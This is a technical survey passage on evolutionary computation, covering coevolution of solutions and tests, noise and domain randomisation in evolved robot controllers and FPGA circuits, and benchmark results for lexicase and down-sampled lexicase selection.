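The coevolutionary algorithm keeps one solution and one test and changes them in turn. It first makes *λ* mutated copies of the solution and keeps one that passes the current test, if any does. It then mutates the test and keeps a copy that the current solution fails. The solution and the test therefore take turns being slightly ahead, and both gain 1s. If a mutated test is too hard for any of the next solutions to pass, they all score the same and the search wanders at random.

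Lehre and Lin proved that the algorithm comes close to the optimum in an expected time proportional to *λn* if the mutation rate is low, *λ* is large, and the search starts from strings of 0s and restarts at regular intervals. With many offspring, a slight overshoot is far more common than a big one, so one side rarely gets far ahead of the other. They also proved that an ordinary evolutionary algorithm, which treats the solution and the test as a single string and scores it by whether the solution passes, takes exponential time.

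That ordinary algorithm is a weak baseline, because its scoring rewards an easy test as much as a good solution. Fresh random tests would be a more natural comparison, but they would do badly here too. A random test of 1,000 bits has about 500 1s, and fewer than one in a billion has more than 600. Such tests would almost never distinguish a solution with 700 1s from one with 600.

The proof also requires far more offspring than the search seems to need. For strings of 1,000 bits and 0.6 flips per string, it requires *λ* to be more than 10⁵⁴, but in Lehre and Lin's experiments 1,000 offspring were enough, even from random starting points. They tried mutation rates from 0.2 to 2.2 flips per string, with 100 runs at each. The search was fastest at 0.6 and became inefficient at high rates, as the theory predicts.

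More recent work covers some richer games. Benford and Lehre proved that one algorithm finds, with high probability, an optimal strategy for the game Reciprocal LeadingOnes. In *Analysis of a Pairwise Dominance Coevolutionary Algorithm And DefendIt*, Lehre, Hevia Fajardo and colleagues ran experiments with Lehre's pair-copying algorithm on another game. None of these proofs applies to sorting networks.

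### What the guarantees leave out

All of these guarantees are relative to *g* and to the available tests. De Jong and Pollack's two-way requirement shows which kinds of exploit they cover. The requirement can hold in a test gap, because some possible test would expose the exploit even though the search hasn't found it yet. An omitted objective breaks the requirement, because a solution can be worse in a way that no test reveals. An evaluator fault also breaks it, because *g* then reports false improvements or misses real failures.

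When the requirement fails, a guarantee of steady progress can preserve the exploit. No solution can dominate one that passes every test, so de Jong's archive would never remove GenProg's empty-list routine. It would also reject a correct sorting routine found later, because the two would have identical results on all the stored tests. The archive would keep whichever came first, and random changes are much more likely to produce the empty-list routine first.

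A single wrong entry in the answer key can do lasting damage. Suppose the key marks the correct answer to one question as wrong, and a defective program happens to give the answer the key lists as right. That question then distinguishes the defective program from the correct one. An archive that selects questions for distinguishing between programs will keep this one permanently, and the defective program will stay on the Pareto front as long as the question is kept.

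The range of possible tests matters just as much. If every test that could evolve strictly alternated food and poison, the networks' shortcut would be optimal by average score, worst-case score and Pareto dominance.

Even with a sound *g* and a good range of tests, coevolution can fail because of the way the two populations affect each other.

### Cycling and archives of past opponents

Cycling can occur when superiority is *intransitive*, meaning that A beats B and B beats C, but C beats A. Watson and Pollack studied this in *Coevolutionary Dynamics in a Minimal Substrate* (2001), using "number games" in which each player is just one or a few numbers and the experimenter can see exactly how good it is.

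In one game of this type, each player is a pair of numbers, higher is better, and a contest compares two players only on the number where they are closest. The player (6, 3) beats (5, 5), because they are closest on the first number, where 6 is higher. The player (3, 4) then beats (6, 3) on the second number. Two successive wins have led from (5, 5) to (3, 4), which is worse on both numbers. Since (5, 5) would beat (3, 4), the cycle can repeat.

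Selection is based only on wins, so Watson and Pollack separate a player's perceived performance from its performance on an external measure. The distinction also matters for maximin problems. Lehre found that even on the simple function above, four solution–test pairs can form a cycle in which each dominates the next.

Cartlidge and Bullock (2004), in *Unpicking Tartan CIAO Plots*, produced regular cycles by evolving two populations of 20 rock–paper–scissors players. Each player chose among the three moves with fixed probabilities. When one population leaned towards paper, the other gained by playing scissors, which made rock worthwhile for the first, and so on. A full cycle took about 40 generations.

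Cycles are hard to recognise in a more complicated task. A graph of scores over time doesn't help, because the opponents change along with the players. A common method is to wait until the run has ended, match the best player of each generation against the best opponents of all earlier generations, and shade a grid according to the results. Steady progress should produce a smooth gradient, and regular cycling should produce diagonal bands. Cartlidge and Bullock found 22 such plots in the literature. Eight showed progress, four showed no progress, ten had an irregular tartan pattern, and none had regular bands. Some researchers had read the tartan pattern as a sign of cycling, but Cartlidge and Bullock showed that random drift can produce it too.

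The usual fix is to keep past opponents and continue using them as tests. A player that beats only the current opponents then scores worse because it loses to the older ones. According to de Jong, most such archives store the best individuals from several past generations and test newcomers on a sample of them. This doesn't guarantee that the population keeps its earlier gains, because a strong player isn't necessarily an informative test.

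Anyone using an archive must also choose a solution concept. In rock–paper–scissors, always playing rock is on the Pareto front because nothing does better against scissors. The same reasoning applies to always playing paper and always playing scissors, so a Pareto archive would hold all three without identifying a best one. Under maximin, the solution is the player that chooses each move a third of the time. The *Nash memory* of Ficici and Pollack, an archive that de Jong describes, looks for this kind of balanced mixture. With unlimited memory, it can guarantee steady progress in games where both sides draw on the same strategies.

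The best evidence on cycling outside such games concerns a different remedy, the fixed grid positions that Pagie and Hogeweg used on the density task.

### Disengagement and milder parasites

Disengagement usually begins because one side has the easier job. At the start of a run, for instance, it is much easier to find lists that a random network fails to sort than to find a network that sorts them.

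*Learning lessons from the common cold* models this imbalance with 25 hosts and 25 parasites. Each host is a string of 100 bits, and its strength is its number of 1s. Each parasite has two such strings, and its strength is the number of positions where at least one of them has a 1. All the strings start as 0s. Each generation, every individual meets five random opponents, and the stronger one wins each contest. Without selection, mutation alone would bring the hosts to a strength of about 50 and the parasites to about 75.

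When each extra win raised a parasite's score, both populations improved quickly and then stalled. In a run that Cartlidge and Bullock describe as representative, every parasite beat every host from about generation 75 to generation 450. With no differences in score to select on, both populations drifted back to the levels that mutation alone produces. When each parasite had three strings, the populations disengaged within a generation or two and stayed that way.

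Cartlidge and Bullock's fix, *reduced virulence*, is based on the biology of parasites that spread by contact between hosts, as the common cold does. Such parasites gain if their hosts stay well enough to move around. In the model, a parasite earned the highest reward when hosts won 25% of their contests against it, and less if they won more or fewer. With this change the two populations stayed engaged, including in every run with three-string parasites, and both became stronger. The hosts still fell short of a perfect string, possibly because a fixed target of 25% holds the parasites back even when the hosts could cope with more.

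To see whether the repair helps on a practical problem, Cartlidge and Bullock evolved sorting networks for 13 inputs. Each network had 45 comparators, the smallest number then known to be enough, which an earlier coevolutionary search had found. Each parasite was a group of 40 lists, and they tested each network against one parasite per generation. They did 30 runs for each combination of scoring method and population size, with populations ranging from 25 to 100. Every run had the same computing time, and they checked the best networks on every possible binary input.

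Reduced virulence clearly improved the networks when each population had 25 members, but the benefit shrank as the populations grew. This fits the explanation that reduced virulence helps by preventing disengagement, because all members of one population are less likely to beat all members of the other when both populations are large. Cartlidge and Bullock call the result suggestive but "certainly not conclusive" about the cause. Milder parasites might instead have helped by making the tests easier early on. The result also gives little reason to expect much benefit in populations as large as Hillis's 65,536.

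Cartlidge (2004) reports in the thesis *Rules of Engagement* that reduced virulence outperformed the only known competing methods on both simple and complex problems. This method is one of the few repairs with controlled evidence from a task that engineers care about, sorting networks, though these can be checked for correctness unusually reliably.

De Jong and Pollack's scoring is another defence, because a test that every solution fails does not distinguish between solutions and so scores zero. It works only while the search can still find a test of intermediate difficulty. If all the solutions are far too weak for the tests the search can reach, every test scores zero and selection among the tests stops as well.

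### Tacit collusion

Sometimes neither population is far ahead, yet both stop improving because each does well enough against the other's current behaviour. Cartlidge calls this a *mediocre stable state* and compares it to an ordinary search getting stuck on a design it can't improve in small steps.

Blair and Pollack, in *What makes a good co-evolutionary learning environment?*, describe learning as a "meta-game" between two influences. The *performer* stands for changes that make a player better at its task, and the *infiltrator* stands for changes that spread by limiting what other players can do, for example by steering games towards particular situations.

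Suppose some players usually steer a game into an opening X. Other players then gain by specialising in X, and the more of them specialise, the more worthwhile it becomes to choose X. These two tendencies reinforce each other, and the population ends up exploring a narrow part of the game without any player planning it.

A second population can break the loop. If its members become good at X, players in the first population gain by choosing something else. But if both populations can steer towards X and both specialise in it, this creates a new loop between them that may outweigh the pressure to choose something else. Other forms of collusion include drawing endlessly and taking turns giving each other easy wins.

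Blair and Pollack think some tasks inherently prevent collusion, and their main example is backgammon. In the early 1990s Gerald Tesauro trained a neural network by having it play against itself, and it surpassed a network trained on an expert's choices. Many researchers credited Tesauro's learning algorithm. Blair and Pollack then tried a much cruder method. They started with a network whose settings were all zero, added random noise to make a challenger, and moved the champion's settings 5% of the way towards the challenger's whenever the challenger won at least three games out of four. They later raised the requirement to five wins out of six, and then to seven out of eight.

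After 100,000 generations, the network won 40% of its games against a strong public program that Tesauro had trained on expert preferences. Pollack and Blair also matched players from throughout the run against saved players from generations 1,000, 10,000 and 100,000, and found noisy but nearly continuous improvement. An earlier version without the stricter requirements had reached 33% against the public program before faltering.

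Because this simple method worked, Blair and Pollack conclude that much of Tesauro's success probably came from the game itself. Backgammon has no draws, and the dice make it difficult for players to stay within a narrow range of positions or to arrange an easy win. They measured how reversible the game is by replaying positions with 200 different sequences of dice rolls. While the two sides' pieces could still block each other, a player's chance of winning typically stayed between about 15% and 85%, so almost every position still offered something to learn from.

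Their explanation is plausible, but they did not test it by changing one feature of backgammon at a time. It doesn't imply that adding randomness will stop collusion in other tasks, and they warn against assuming so. Choosing a suitable task is also of limited use to a designer who already has a task to solve.

Collusion is less of a danger when a test can score only by making solutions fail, because an easy test then scores nothing. Reduced virulence weakens this protection. In the sorting experiment, a parasite could in principle hold its host to 25% with ten lists that every network sorts and thirty that no network sorts. It would get the full reward without helping selection distinguish between networks. Cartlidge found that combining reduced virulence with methods for maintaining variety counteracted mediocre stable states.

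### Over-specialisation

Over-specialisation occurs when a solution needs several qualities but the tests come to measure only some of them, so the solutions improve on those and lose the others. Watson and Pollack included players with more than one number in their number games so that this could happen, and de Jong and Pollack turned the idea into a demanding benchmark called *compare-on-one*.

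In its hardest version, solutions and tests are lists of five numbers. A test checks only the position where its own number is highest, and a solution passes if its number there is at least as high. If all the surviving tests have their highest number in the first position, a solution's other four numbers can fall without affecting its score. De Jong and Pollack made this likely by biasing mutation downwards. Of the mutations that raised one number, 86% lowered another, usually by more. They measured progress by the lowest of a solution's five numbers, so high numbers in some positions could not make up for a low number in another.

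Their algorithm, *DELPHI*, accepts a new solution only if it dominates an existing one. A new test can replace only its own parent, and only if it makes every distinction the parent made and at least one more. This second rule keeps different lines of tests specialised in different positions. In averages over 100 runs of 1,000 generations, the methods with this rule kept improving on all five numbers. Methods without it over-specialised and got worse, including one that gave tests extra credit for making rare distinctions.

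In a separate two-number experiment, de Jong and Pollack rotated the underlying objectives by 30 degrees so that they no longer matched the individual numbers. The evolving tests still identified the directions of the rotated objectives approximately. This is encouraging for problems where nobody knows the objectives in advance, though *g* satisfied the two-way requirement by construction in this experiment.

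DELPHI can stall because it accepts only solutions that are already better. When De Jong later rounded the numbers down to multiples of 0.25 before each comparison, most small improvements became invisible and DELPHI stopped making progress. De Jong's archive also accepts solutions that are merely different in a useful way. On a three-number version, averaged over 50 runs, it kept improving over 10,000 generations, while two ordinary coevolutionary methods got worse.

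The archive's collection of tests grew throughout. De Jong reports that a version with a limited number of layers kept the collection small and still made sustained progress on the same problem, though that progress was not guaranteed. It remained an open question how much an archive can discard and still be reliable.

All of this evidence on DELPHI and the archive comes from lists of numbers with known objectives. The density task is a less artificial example of over-specialisation. Evolving only the densities was a partial remedy there, but it made successful runs much rarer.

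## Noise and varied conditions in simulators and hardware

Randomly varying the conditions between trials is simpler than evolving test cases, which requires a second population that may cycle, collude with the first or get too far ahead of it. When the designer varies the conditions, a candidate gains little by depending on a feature that is present in one trial and absent in the next. Random conditions avoid the problems of a second population because they don't respond to the candidates, but for the same reason they aren't targeted at the candidates' weaknesses.

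Suppose controller A exploits a quirk in a simulator, scoring 1 when the quirk is present and 0.2 when it is absent, while controller B always scores 0.8. If the quirk is present in every trial, A wins. If the designer gives it a 50% chance of appearing in each trial, A averages 0.6 in the long run and B wins. With only one trial per score, A still beats B half the time. With ten, A beats B only if the quirk appears at least eight times, which has a probability of about 5%.

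### When noise becomes part of the test

Robotics researchers met this problem early because controllers that evolve in a simulator often fail on the real robot, a difference known as the *reality gap*. In 1995 Jakobi, Husbands and Harvey, in *Noise and The Reality Gap*, tested how much noise a simulator should contain. They modelled the Khepera, a two-wheeled robot 5.8 cm across, using measurements of its sensors and motors. They then evolved controllers for two tasks, avoiding obstacles and driving towards a lamp, with no noise, with the amount they had measured on the robot, or with twice that amount. Each combination had five runs. Finally, they loaded the evolved controllers onto the robot and gave each a mark out of 10 for how closely its behaviour matched the simulation:

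| Noise in the simulator | Average match, obstacle avoidance | Average match, light seeking |
|---|---|---|
| None | 6.2 | 5.6 |
| As measured on the robot | 8.0 | 7.8 |
| Twice as much | 6.8 | 5.4 |

Realistic noise gave the best results on both tasks. However, the experimenters scored performance by eye and had only five runs, so the individual failures are more informative than the averages.

One controller from the noiseless simulator turned through exactly 90 degrees at every wall, which let it circle the arena forever and score well. The real robot's turns varied in angle, so it drifted off the circuit. It then hit things because the controller ignored the sensors on one side.

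A controller evolved in the simulator with double noise failed for the opposite reason. It steered towards the lamp with two light sensors, each driving the wheel on the other side. When the robot faced the lamp directly, both sensors were only just lit, too weakly to drive either wheel forwards. In the simulator, the extra noise occasionally raised both readings enough for the robot to advance. The real robot had less noise, so it jittered on the spot and sometimes backed into the rear wall. The controller had evolved to depend on the noise because it was present in every trial.

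### Jakobi's method

In *Evolutionary Robotics and the Radical Envelope of Noise Hypothesis*, Jakobi (1997) turned this lesson into a procedure for building simulators. The procedure starts from the observation that a simulator needs to be accurate only about what a controller uses.

The designer first lists interactions between the robot and its surroundings that are enough for the task, such as how the wheels respond to motor signals. Jakobi calls these the *base set*. The simulator models them, roughly if necessary. Everything else in the simulator is an *implementation aspect*, which needs a value for the program to run but which controllers shouldn't rely on.

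The designer varies the implementation aspects so much from trial to trial that the only practical strategy for a controller is to ignore them. The base set varies less, by roughly as much as the designer thinks the model may be wrong, so that controllers have to tolerate errors of that size. These changes happen between trials as well as within them, and the double-noise simulator lacked the variation between trials. The model also includes realistic sensor noise throughout.

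Each controller's score is its average over several trials. A controller that does well in all of them probably depends only on the base set and can cope with the model's errors. Jakobi hypothesises that such a controller will also work on the real robot.

Jakobi tried this first on a memory task. A Khepera robot drives down the stem of a T-shaped maze and passes a light on one side. At the junction it has to turn towards the side where the light was. The simulator modelled the maze as two straight corridors. When the robot had gone far enough along the first, the program put it in the middle of the second, facing the wall. This left one obvious error, since the simulated robot then had a solid wall behind it where the real maze has an opening. Jakobi made the sensor readings from that stretch of wall unreliable.

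| Feature | Variation between trials | Purpose |
|---|---|---|
| Readings from the wall behind the robot at the junction | Maximum, low or random | Controllers should ignore it |
| Corridor width | 13 to 23 cm | Controllers should not rely on a particular value |
| Length of the first corridor | 40 to 60 cm | The same |
| Length of the lit stretch | 2 to 12 cm | The same |
| Starting direction | Up to 22.5 degrees off straight ahead | The same |
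| Wheel speeds | A fixed error of up to 1 cm per second | Controllers should tolerate errors in the model |
| Distances at which the infrared sensors start to respond and reach their maximum | Shifted within set ranges | The same |

The whole simulator consisted of about 300 lines of code and two small tables of numbers. Each score was the average of ten trials, each lasting 15 simulated seconds. A run took about four hours, whereas the same trials on a real robot would have taken 17 months.

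### What transferred to real robots

Jakobi loaded one typical evolved network onto a Khepera robot and ran it 60 times, in corridors 11, 18 and 23 cm wide. The robot turned correctly every time, even in the 11 cm corridor, which was narrower than any used in simulation. This is good evidence that the controller's true failure rate was below about 5%.

In the second task, a camera robot hanging from a gantry had to approach a white triangle and avoid a white square. Controllers that earlier researchers had evolved for this task on the real robot were about 80% reliable in suitable lighting, but failed completely when the laboratory's flashing lamps, known as the "disco lights", were on.

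Jakobi's simulator did not model the disco lights. On the camera's brightness scale of 0 to 15, it gave points on black walls values between 0 and 13, points on white shapes values of 14 or 15, and points on the floor or ceiling any value. In some trials the values flickered over time within those ranges, in some they changed when the robot turned, and in others they stayed constant. Under the real disco lights, the evolved controller reached the triangle in 195 of 200 trials. In three of the five failures the robot ran out of time, and one happened while Jakobi was blocking the lights.

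These are strong results for such crude simulators, but they don't isolate the effect of the randomisation, because Jakobi reports no runs in the same simulators with the variation switched off. The comparison with the earlier gantry controllers is also uneven. Jakobi changed the type of network and the evolutionary algorithm as well, because repeated runs with the original set-up failed to produce a controller that could cope with the varied simulator.

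A third transfer needed no random variation of the simulator's physics or sensors. In *Running Across the Reality Gap*, Jakobi evolved walking controllers for an eight-legged robot with 16 motors. The simulator was realistic only for good walking, when the legs don't clash and the belly stays off the ground. It scored anything else by simple rules designed to give bad walking low scores. Controllers walked and avoided obstacles on the real robot, though Jakobi gives no trial counts. The protection came from careful design of the fitness function, so the result supports using a minimal simulator more than adding noise.

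### Thompson's circuits

Adrian Thompson, a colleague of Jakobi's at the University of Sussex, avoided simulators. *An Evolved Circuit, Intrinsic in Silicon, Entwined with Physics* (Thompson, 1997) describes evolving a circuit directly on a field-programmable gate array (FPGA), a chip whose internal connections software can change. The circuit had to tell a 1 kHz tone from a 10 kHz tone, giving a steady high voltage for one and a steady low voltage for the other. It had no clock and only 100 of the chip's logic cells. Each cell reacts within a few nanoseconds, around 100,000 times faster than the signals the circuit had to time.

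A candidate was a string of 1,800 bits that set up the 100 cells. Thompson's equipment loaded each of the 50 candidates onto the chip, played it five half-second bursts of each tone in a random order, and scored it by the difference in average output voltage between the two tones. At first, small effects in the measuring equipment gave some credit to useless circuits that just copied the input to the output, and evolution couldn't get past them until Thompson corrected the scoring formula. After two to three weeks and 5,000 generations, the best circuit appeared to work perfectly.

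Only 32 cells affected the circuit's performance. Some of them had no wired path to the output, yet the circuit worked less well when they were held at a constant value. Later analysis suggested that these cells slightly altered the delays on signals passing next to them. The analysts never fully identified how the circuit measured time, and it did not work in a simulator or when they rebuilt it from separate components.

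The circuit therefore relied on physical properties of the chip that human designers normally avoid using. Thompson found that it worked over the 10°C range experienced during evolution, but made occasional errors when a light bulb warmed the chip or an open window cooled it. When he loaded the circuit onto a different part of the same chip, its score fell by about 7%. Another member of the population scored within 0.1% of perfect in the new position, and 100 more generations restored perfect performance. Moving the new population back to the original position caused a similar loss. Performance also fell on another chip of the same model.

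So the circuit was fitted to one patch of silicon, though less tightly than its reputation suggests. *Evolving oscillators in silico* (1999) reports a similar dependence in other evolved circuits, whose frequency varied with the temperature and the individual chip. These circuits also met their target by *aliasing*, in which a fast signal looks like a slower one because it is sampled too rarely. For example, a 1,100 Hz signal sampled 1,000 times a second looks like 100 Hz. Changing the sampling rate at random between trials would remove this exploit, because at 1,050 samples a second the same signal looks like 50 Hz.

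Thompson's remedy was to score every circuit under several conditions. Thompson originally planned to use about ten chips from different batches, held at different temperatures and supply voltages. In the follow-up, Thompson continued evolving the first experiment's final population on five chips kept at the extremes of the conditions the circuit would have to tolerate. The chips differed in temperature, power supply, manufacture, packaging and the position of the circuit on the chip, among other things. Reasonably robust circuits emerged in four out of five cases. *Explorations in design space*, which sets out this strategy, describes practically useful circuits of this unconventional kind as "in sight".

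The manufacturer then discontinued the chip, and work on this kind of circuit largely stopped. Whitley, Yoder and Carpenter (2021), in *Resurrecting FPGA Intrinsic Analog Evolvable Hardware*, revived the work on a newer model and tested whether individual chips still differ enough to matter. They loaded one hand-designed oscillator onto four chips of the same model in the same room. Its frequency ranged from 9.37 to 9.91 MHz, a spread of about 6%, so a circuit that evolves on one of these chips could easily fail on another.

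Evolving a circuit on five chips prepares it for all the others only if conditions are similar enough that doing well on a few makes doing well on the rest likely. Test inputs are not always related in this way. A circuit that gets some rows of a multiplication table right may well get others wrong. Julian Miller and Peter Thomson evolved circuits to multiply three-bit numbers, using only part of the table to score each generation. They found no fully correct circuit, even when they drew a new random part each time.

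### Lucky scores

Noise also creates a new way for a candidate to score well without deserving it. Imagine 1,000 equally good candidates, each with one trial, and measurement noise with a standard deviation of 0.05. On average, the highest of 1,000 draws from a normal distribution lies 3.24 standard deviations above the mean, so the winner's score overstates its quality by

3.24 × 0.05 ≈ 0.16.

Averaging *n* trials divides the standard deviation by √*n*. With 25 trials per candidate, the standard deviation falls to 0.01 and the overstatement to about 0.03. Thompson's first generation had a small overstatement of this kind. Its top-scoring circuit produced a constant 5 volts whatever the input, and it scored slightly above zero only because of noise.

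If all the candidates are equally good, choosing a lucky one does no harm beyond making the designer overestimate it. Noise does more damage when it outweighs real differences between candidates. If one candidate is better than another by 0.01 and the noise has a standard deviation of 0.05, a single trial of each picks the better one only 56% of the time. Picking it 95% of the time takes about 135 trials of each, and doubling the noise quadruples that number.

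Luck can also favour inconsistency, which is heritable. A candidate that does very well on some trials and very badly on others will reach the top of the ranking more often than a steady one with the same average. Jakobi and colleagues saw such "hit or miss" strategies evolve in their noiseless simulator. Each score averaged only two trials from random starting positions, so a brittle controller could score well by getting two favourable starts.

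Keeping old scores makes this worse. Many evolutionary algorithms use *elitism*, which copies the best candidate unchanged into the next generation. If the program also keeps that candidate's score, a lucky result stands until another candidate beats it. After 100 generations of 1,000 equally good newcomers with one trial each, the record is the highest of 100,000 noisy scores and overstates its holder's quality by about 0.22. A newcomer that is better by 0.1 then has less than a 1% chance of beating the record in its one trial. The search therefore rejects nearly all such improvements and appears to have stalled at a high level.

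The remedy is *re-evaluation*, which means running the survivors again and replacing or averaging their scores. If the record holder is run again alongside the newcomer, the newcomer wins about 92% of the time. In the T-maze experiment, Jakobi rescored both parents every time they produced an offspring, which tripled the number of evaluations. Giving every candidate one trial and repeating only the best takes fewer runs. With 1,000 candidates, giving 25 new trials to each of the top 20 takes 500 runs, compared with 24,000 to bring the whole population up to 25 trials. The highest of the 20 new averages will still be about 0.02 too high if those candidates are equally good, so an unbiased final figure needs another set of trials.

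A lucky measurement can look like progress, as may have happened when Whitley and colleagues evolved an oscillator. They counted each circuit's pulses for one second and scored it as one divided by its distance from the target frequency. Late in the run, the best score rose from a quarter of the maximum to the maximum within five generations. Under that formula, the rise corresponds to getting only about three pulses per second closer to the target. When they measured the finished circuit repeatedly, its frequency was off target by as much as 100 Hz. The rise could easily have come from a circuit that happened to be on target during its one-second test.

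### Domain randomisation and its limits

Robot learning now relies heavily on Jakobi's idea under the name *domain randomisation*. Most of this work trains neural networks by methods other than evolution, but the simulator still changes its appearance or physics between episodes. In 2017 Josh Tobin and colleagues trained a network to locate objects by showing it only simulated images with random, deliberately unrealistic textures, and it located real objects to within about 1.5 cm.

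A designer has to decide how wide to make the random ranges, and Jakobi's gantry runs showed the harm in making them too wide for the learning method. In 2019 OpenAI automated this choice for a robot hand that learned to solve a Rubik's Cube in simulation. The training program widened each range only once the hand could handle the current one. The real hand solved the cube about 60% of the time, and 20% of the time from the hardest scrambles.

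Wide ranges can also produce controllers that work in every condition but not very well. A robot that must be safe on slippery and grippy floors, with heavy and light limbs, has to move in a way that suits them all. In 2025, Tairan He and colleagues argued that randomisation often leads to overcautious behaviour. To train a humanoid robot to perform agile movements, they instead recorded how the real robot departed from the simulation and used the recordings to correct the simulator. Controllers retrained in the corrected simulator followed the intended movements more closely than ones that relied on randomisation.

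The more basic limit is that variation prevents controllers from exploiting a feature only if somebody thought to vary it. Jakobi calls identifying the features that need varying the hardest part of the method, because they can be accidents of how the designer wrote the program. For example, if a real sensor returns values between 0 and 13, a simulator that always returns 7 is within the correct range but gives controllers a regularity they can learn to use.

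Some exploits work however much the conditions vary. Feldt's aircraft brakes scored well because a huge force overflowed the simulator's arithmetic, and they could still apply such forces in every trial if the aircraft's weight or speed changed. Similarly, John Koza's group couldn't build some of its analogue circuits because the simulator had allowed impossibly high currents, and testing those designs at random temperatures wouldn't have exposed the error.

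Varying the evaluator can help with faults like these. Adrian Stoica's group found that transistor circuits evolved on real hardware sometimes failed in simulation, so they scored some circuits in each generation on the hardware and others in the simulator. A design has to work in both to survive many generations, and exploiting the simulator's arithmetic doesn't raise its score on the chip. Such an exploit still helps a design survive only if hardware trials are too rare to outweigh its high scores in simulation.

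## Benchmark comparisons of lexicase selection and random test subsets

Jakobi scored each robot controller by its average over several trials, and most evolutionary searches combine test results in the same way. Selecting programs by their average can leave a population failing the same test indefinitely. Suppose the best programs pass 99 tests out of 100 and all fail the same one. A mutation then produces a program that passes the missing test but breaks three others. Its average is 97%, so it loses to every program on 99%, and its solution to the missing test disappears. The population can usually learn to pass that test only if a single mutation fixes it while breaking almost no others.

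Lexicase selection, which Lee Spector proposed in 2012, chooses parents without computing an average.

### How lexicase selection chooses a parent

The search runs every program on every test once per generation and stores the results. To choose one parent, it then does the following:

1. Shuffle the tests into a random order and make every program a contender.
2. Find the best result that any contender achieved on the first test, and remove every contender that did worse.
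3. If one contender is left, make it the parent.
4. Otherwise, go on to the next test and filter again. If several contenders are left when the tests run out, pick one of them at random.

The search reshuffles the tests for every parent. Here are the errors of four programs on four tests, where lower is better:

| Program | Test 1 | Test 2 | Test 3 | Test 4 | Average error |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
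| A | 1 | 1 | 1 | 2 | 1.25 |
| B | 0 | 0 | 3 | 3 | 1.5 |
| C | 0 | 3 | 0 | 3 | 1.5 |
| D | 4 | 4 | 4 | 0 | 3 |

Suppose the shuffled order is 1, 4, 2, 3. Test 1 removes A and D. Test 4 removes neither B nor C, because both have an error of 3. Test 2 removes C, so B becomes the parent. If the next shuffle puts test 4 first, D becomes the parent immediately, although its average error is twice that of B or C.

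Over all possible test orders, lexicase selection gives B and C each a 3/8 chance of becoming the parent and D a 1/4 chance. A has no chance because it isn't the best on any single test. D is a *specialist*, a program that beats the others on some tests but does badly on average. The usual alternative, *tournament selection*, draws a few programs at random and picks the one with the best average as the parent. It would favour A, and D would lose to any other program in the draw.

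Strict lexicase selection suits tests with exact answers. When errors vary continuously, as when fitting a formula to measurements, two programs almost never tie, so the first test decides nearly every choice. *ε-lexicase selection* keeps every remaining program whose error is within ε of the lowest. It usually sets ε to the median absolute deviation, which is the median distance of the errors from their median. If five programs have errors of 1, 2, 3, 5 and 9, the median is 3 and the distances from it are 2, 1, 0, 2 and 6, so ε is 2 and the programs with errors of 1, 2 and 3 stay in.

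*A Comprehensive Survey on Lexicase Selection* (Geiger, Schweim and colleagues, 2026) covers 299 papers and describes many other variants. Batch-lexicase selection filters programs by their average performance on a small group of tests at a time. DALex gives the tests new random weights for each parent it selects, then picks the program with the lowest weighted error. It performs about as well as the original lexicase selection and runs much faster, which matters because the original's worst-case running time grows with the square of the population size.

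### The founding results

Helmuth, Spector and Matheson (2014), in *Solving Uncompromising Problems with Lexicase Selection*, tested the method on problems where a program counts as a solution only if it does as well as possible on every test. They compared it with tournament selection and *implicit fitness sharing*, which divides the credit for each test among the programs that solve it, so rarely solved tests are worth more. Williams tried a similar weighting on the surface-fitting task, with little success.

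Every method had the same population size and the same limit on generations. The table gives the percentage of runs that found a solution, using the best tournament size for each of the other two methods:

| Problem | Tests | Lexicase | Tournament | Implicit fitness sharing |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Algebra problem, first version | 27 | 99% | 7% | 73% |
| Algebra problem, second version | 27 | 100% | 26% | 88% |
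| Multiplying two 3-bit numbers | 64 | 100% | 0% | Not run |
| Factorials of 1 to 10 | 10 | 51% | 1% | 0% |
| Word count | 242 | 5.5% | 0% | 0% |

The algebra problem is to find a formula that uses a single given operation on the numbers 0, 1 and 2. The formula must return *x* when *x* and *y* differ, and *z* when they are equal. The word count problem is to write a program that counts the characters, words and lines in a short file. Each method had 200 runs on word count and 100 on each of the other problems, so the last row means 11 successes against none.

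These differences are too large to be due to chance. On the first algebra problem, the best alternative was 26 percentage points behind lexicase selection. But with lexicase selection, each generation took about twice as long on the algebra problems, and on the multiplier it took 464 seconds, compared with 71 for the slowest tournament runs.

Miller and Thomson failed to evolve a correct three-bit multiplier from part of the multiplication table. Helmuth and colleagues used all 64 rows and tournament selection still never succeeded, so missing tests did not cause that failure.

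One set of factorial runs shows how a useless program can score well on average. Large factorials produce errors so big that they outweigh the small ones, so Helmuth and colleagues also tried tournament selection with every error rescaled to lie between 0 and 1. Many of these runs filled up with programs that returned their input unchanged. Such a program is right for 1 and 2 and only 3 away from the factorial of 3, and most random programs scored no better.

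Helmuth and colleagues suggest that lexicase selection works partly by keeping the population varied. On the word count problem, at least 93% of programs had a distinct pattern of outputs after the first ten generations. Choosing specialists probably matters too, since the survey describes later experiments in which success also depended on it. Specialists' partial solutions can lead to a program that passes every test.

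### Testing on a random subset

Running all the tests takes a lot of computation. A search with 1,000 programs, 200 tests and 300 generations requires 60 million program runs. With down-sampling to a new random quarter of the tests each generation, the same number of runs is enough for 1,200 generations.

Helmuth and Spector (2021), in *Problem-solving benefits of down-sampled lexicase selection*, compared lexicase selection using all the tests with lexicase selection using random subsets of them. Each method had 100 runs on each of 51 programming exercises, with equal numbers of program executions. Using a quarter of the tests gave significantly more successes on 17 exercises and significantly fewer on none. On Fizz Buzz, successes rose from 25 to 74.

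Helmuth and Spector also tried subsets of 1% to 50% of the tests on 12 of the exercises. Subsets of 2% gave the highest average success, even though that meant only two tests per generation for seven of the exercises. With very small subsets, however, some runs never finished in a reasonable time, because many programs passed the one or two tests in use and the system then had to check each of them on the full set.

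The random subset needs to keep changing during a run. Helmuth and Spector got significantly fewer successes on 11 of the 12 exercises when they used the same ten random tests throughout a run than when they used a changing 10% sample. On the Mirror Image exercise, successes fell from 99 to 13. A likely reason is that programs can pass ten fixed tests without solving the problem, and then fail the unseen tests that success also required.

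### Why down-sampling helps

Helmuth and Spector tested three explanations for why down-sampling works. One was that extra generations allow longer lines of descent. When they used the saved program runs for larger populations instead, the results were about as good. Another was that changing the tests helps by changing the population's environment. To check this, they ran every program on every test in each generation but used only a random 10% of the tests to choose each parent. This did about as well as down-sampling on two exercises over 3,000 generations and far better on a third, with 90 successes against 19. The method isn't a practical alternative because it used ten times as many program runs, but the result is evidence that changing the tests is not what makes down-sampling work.

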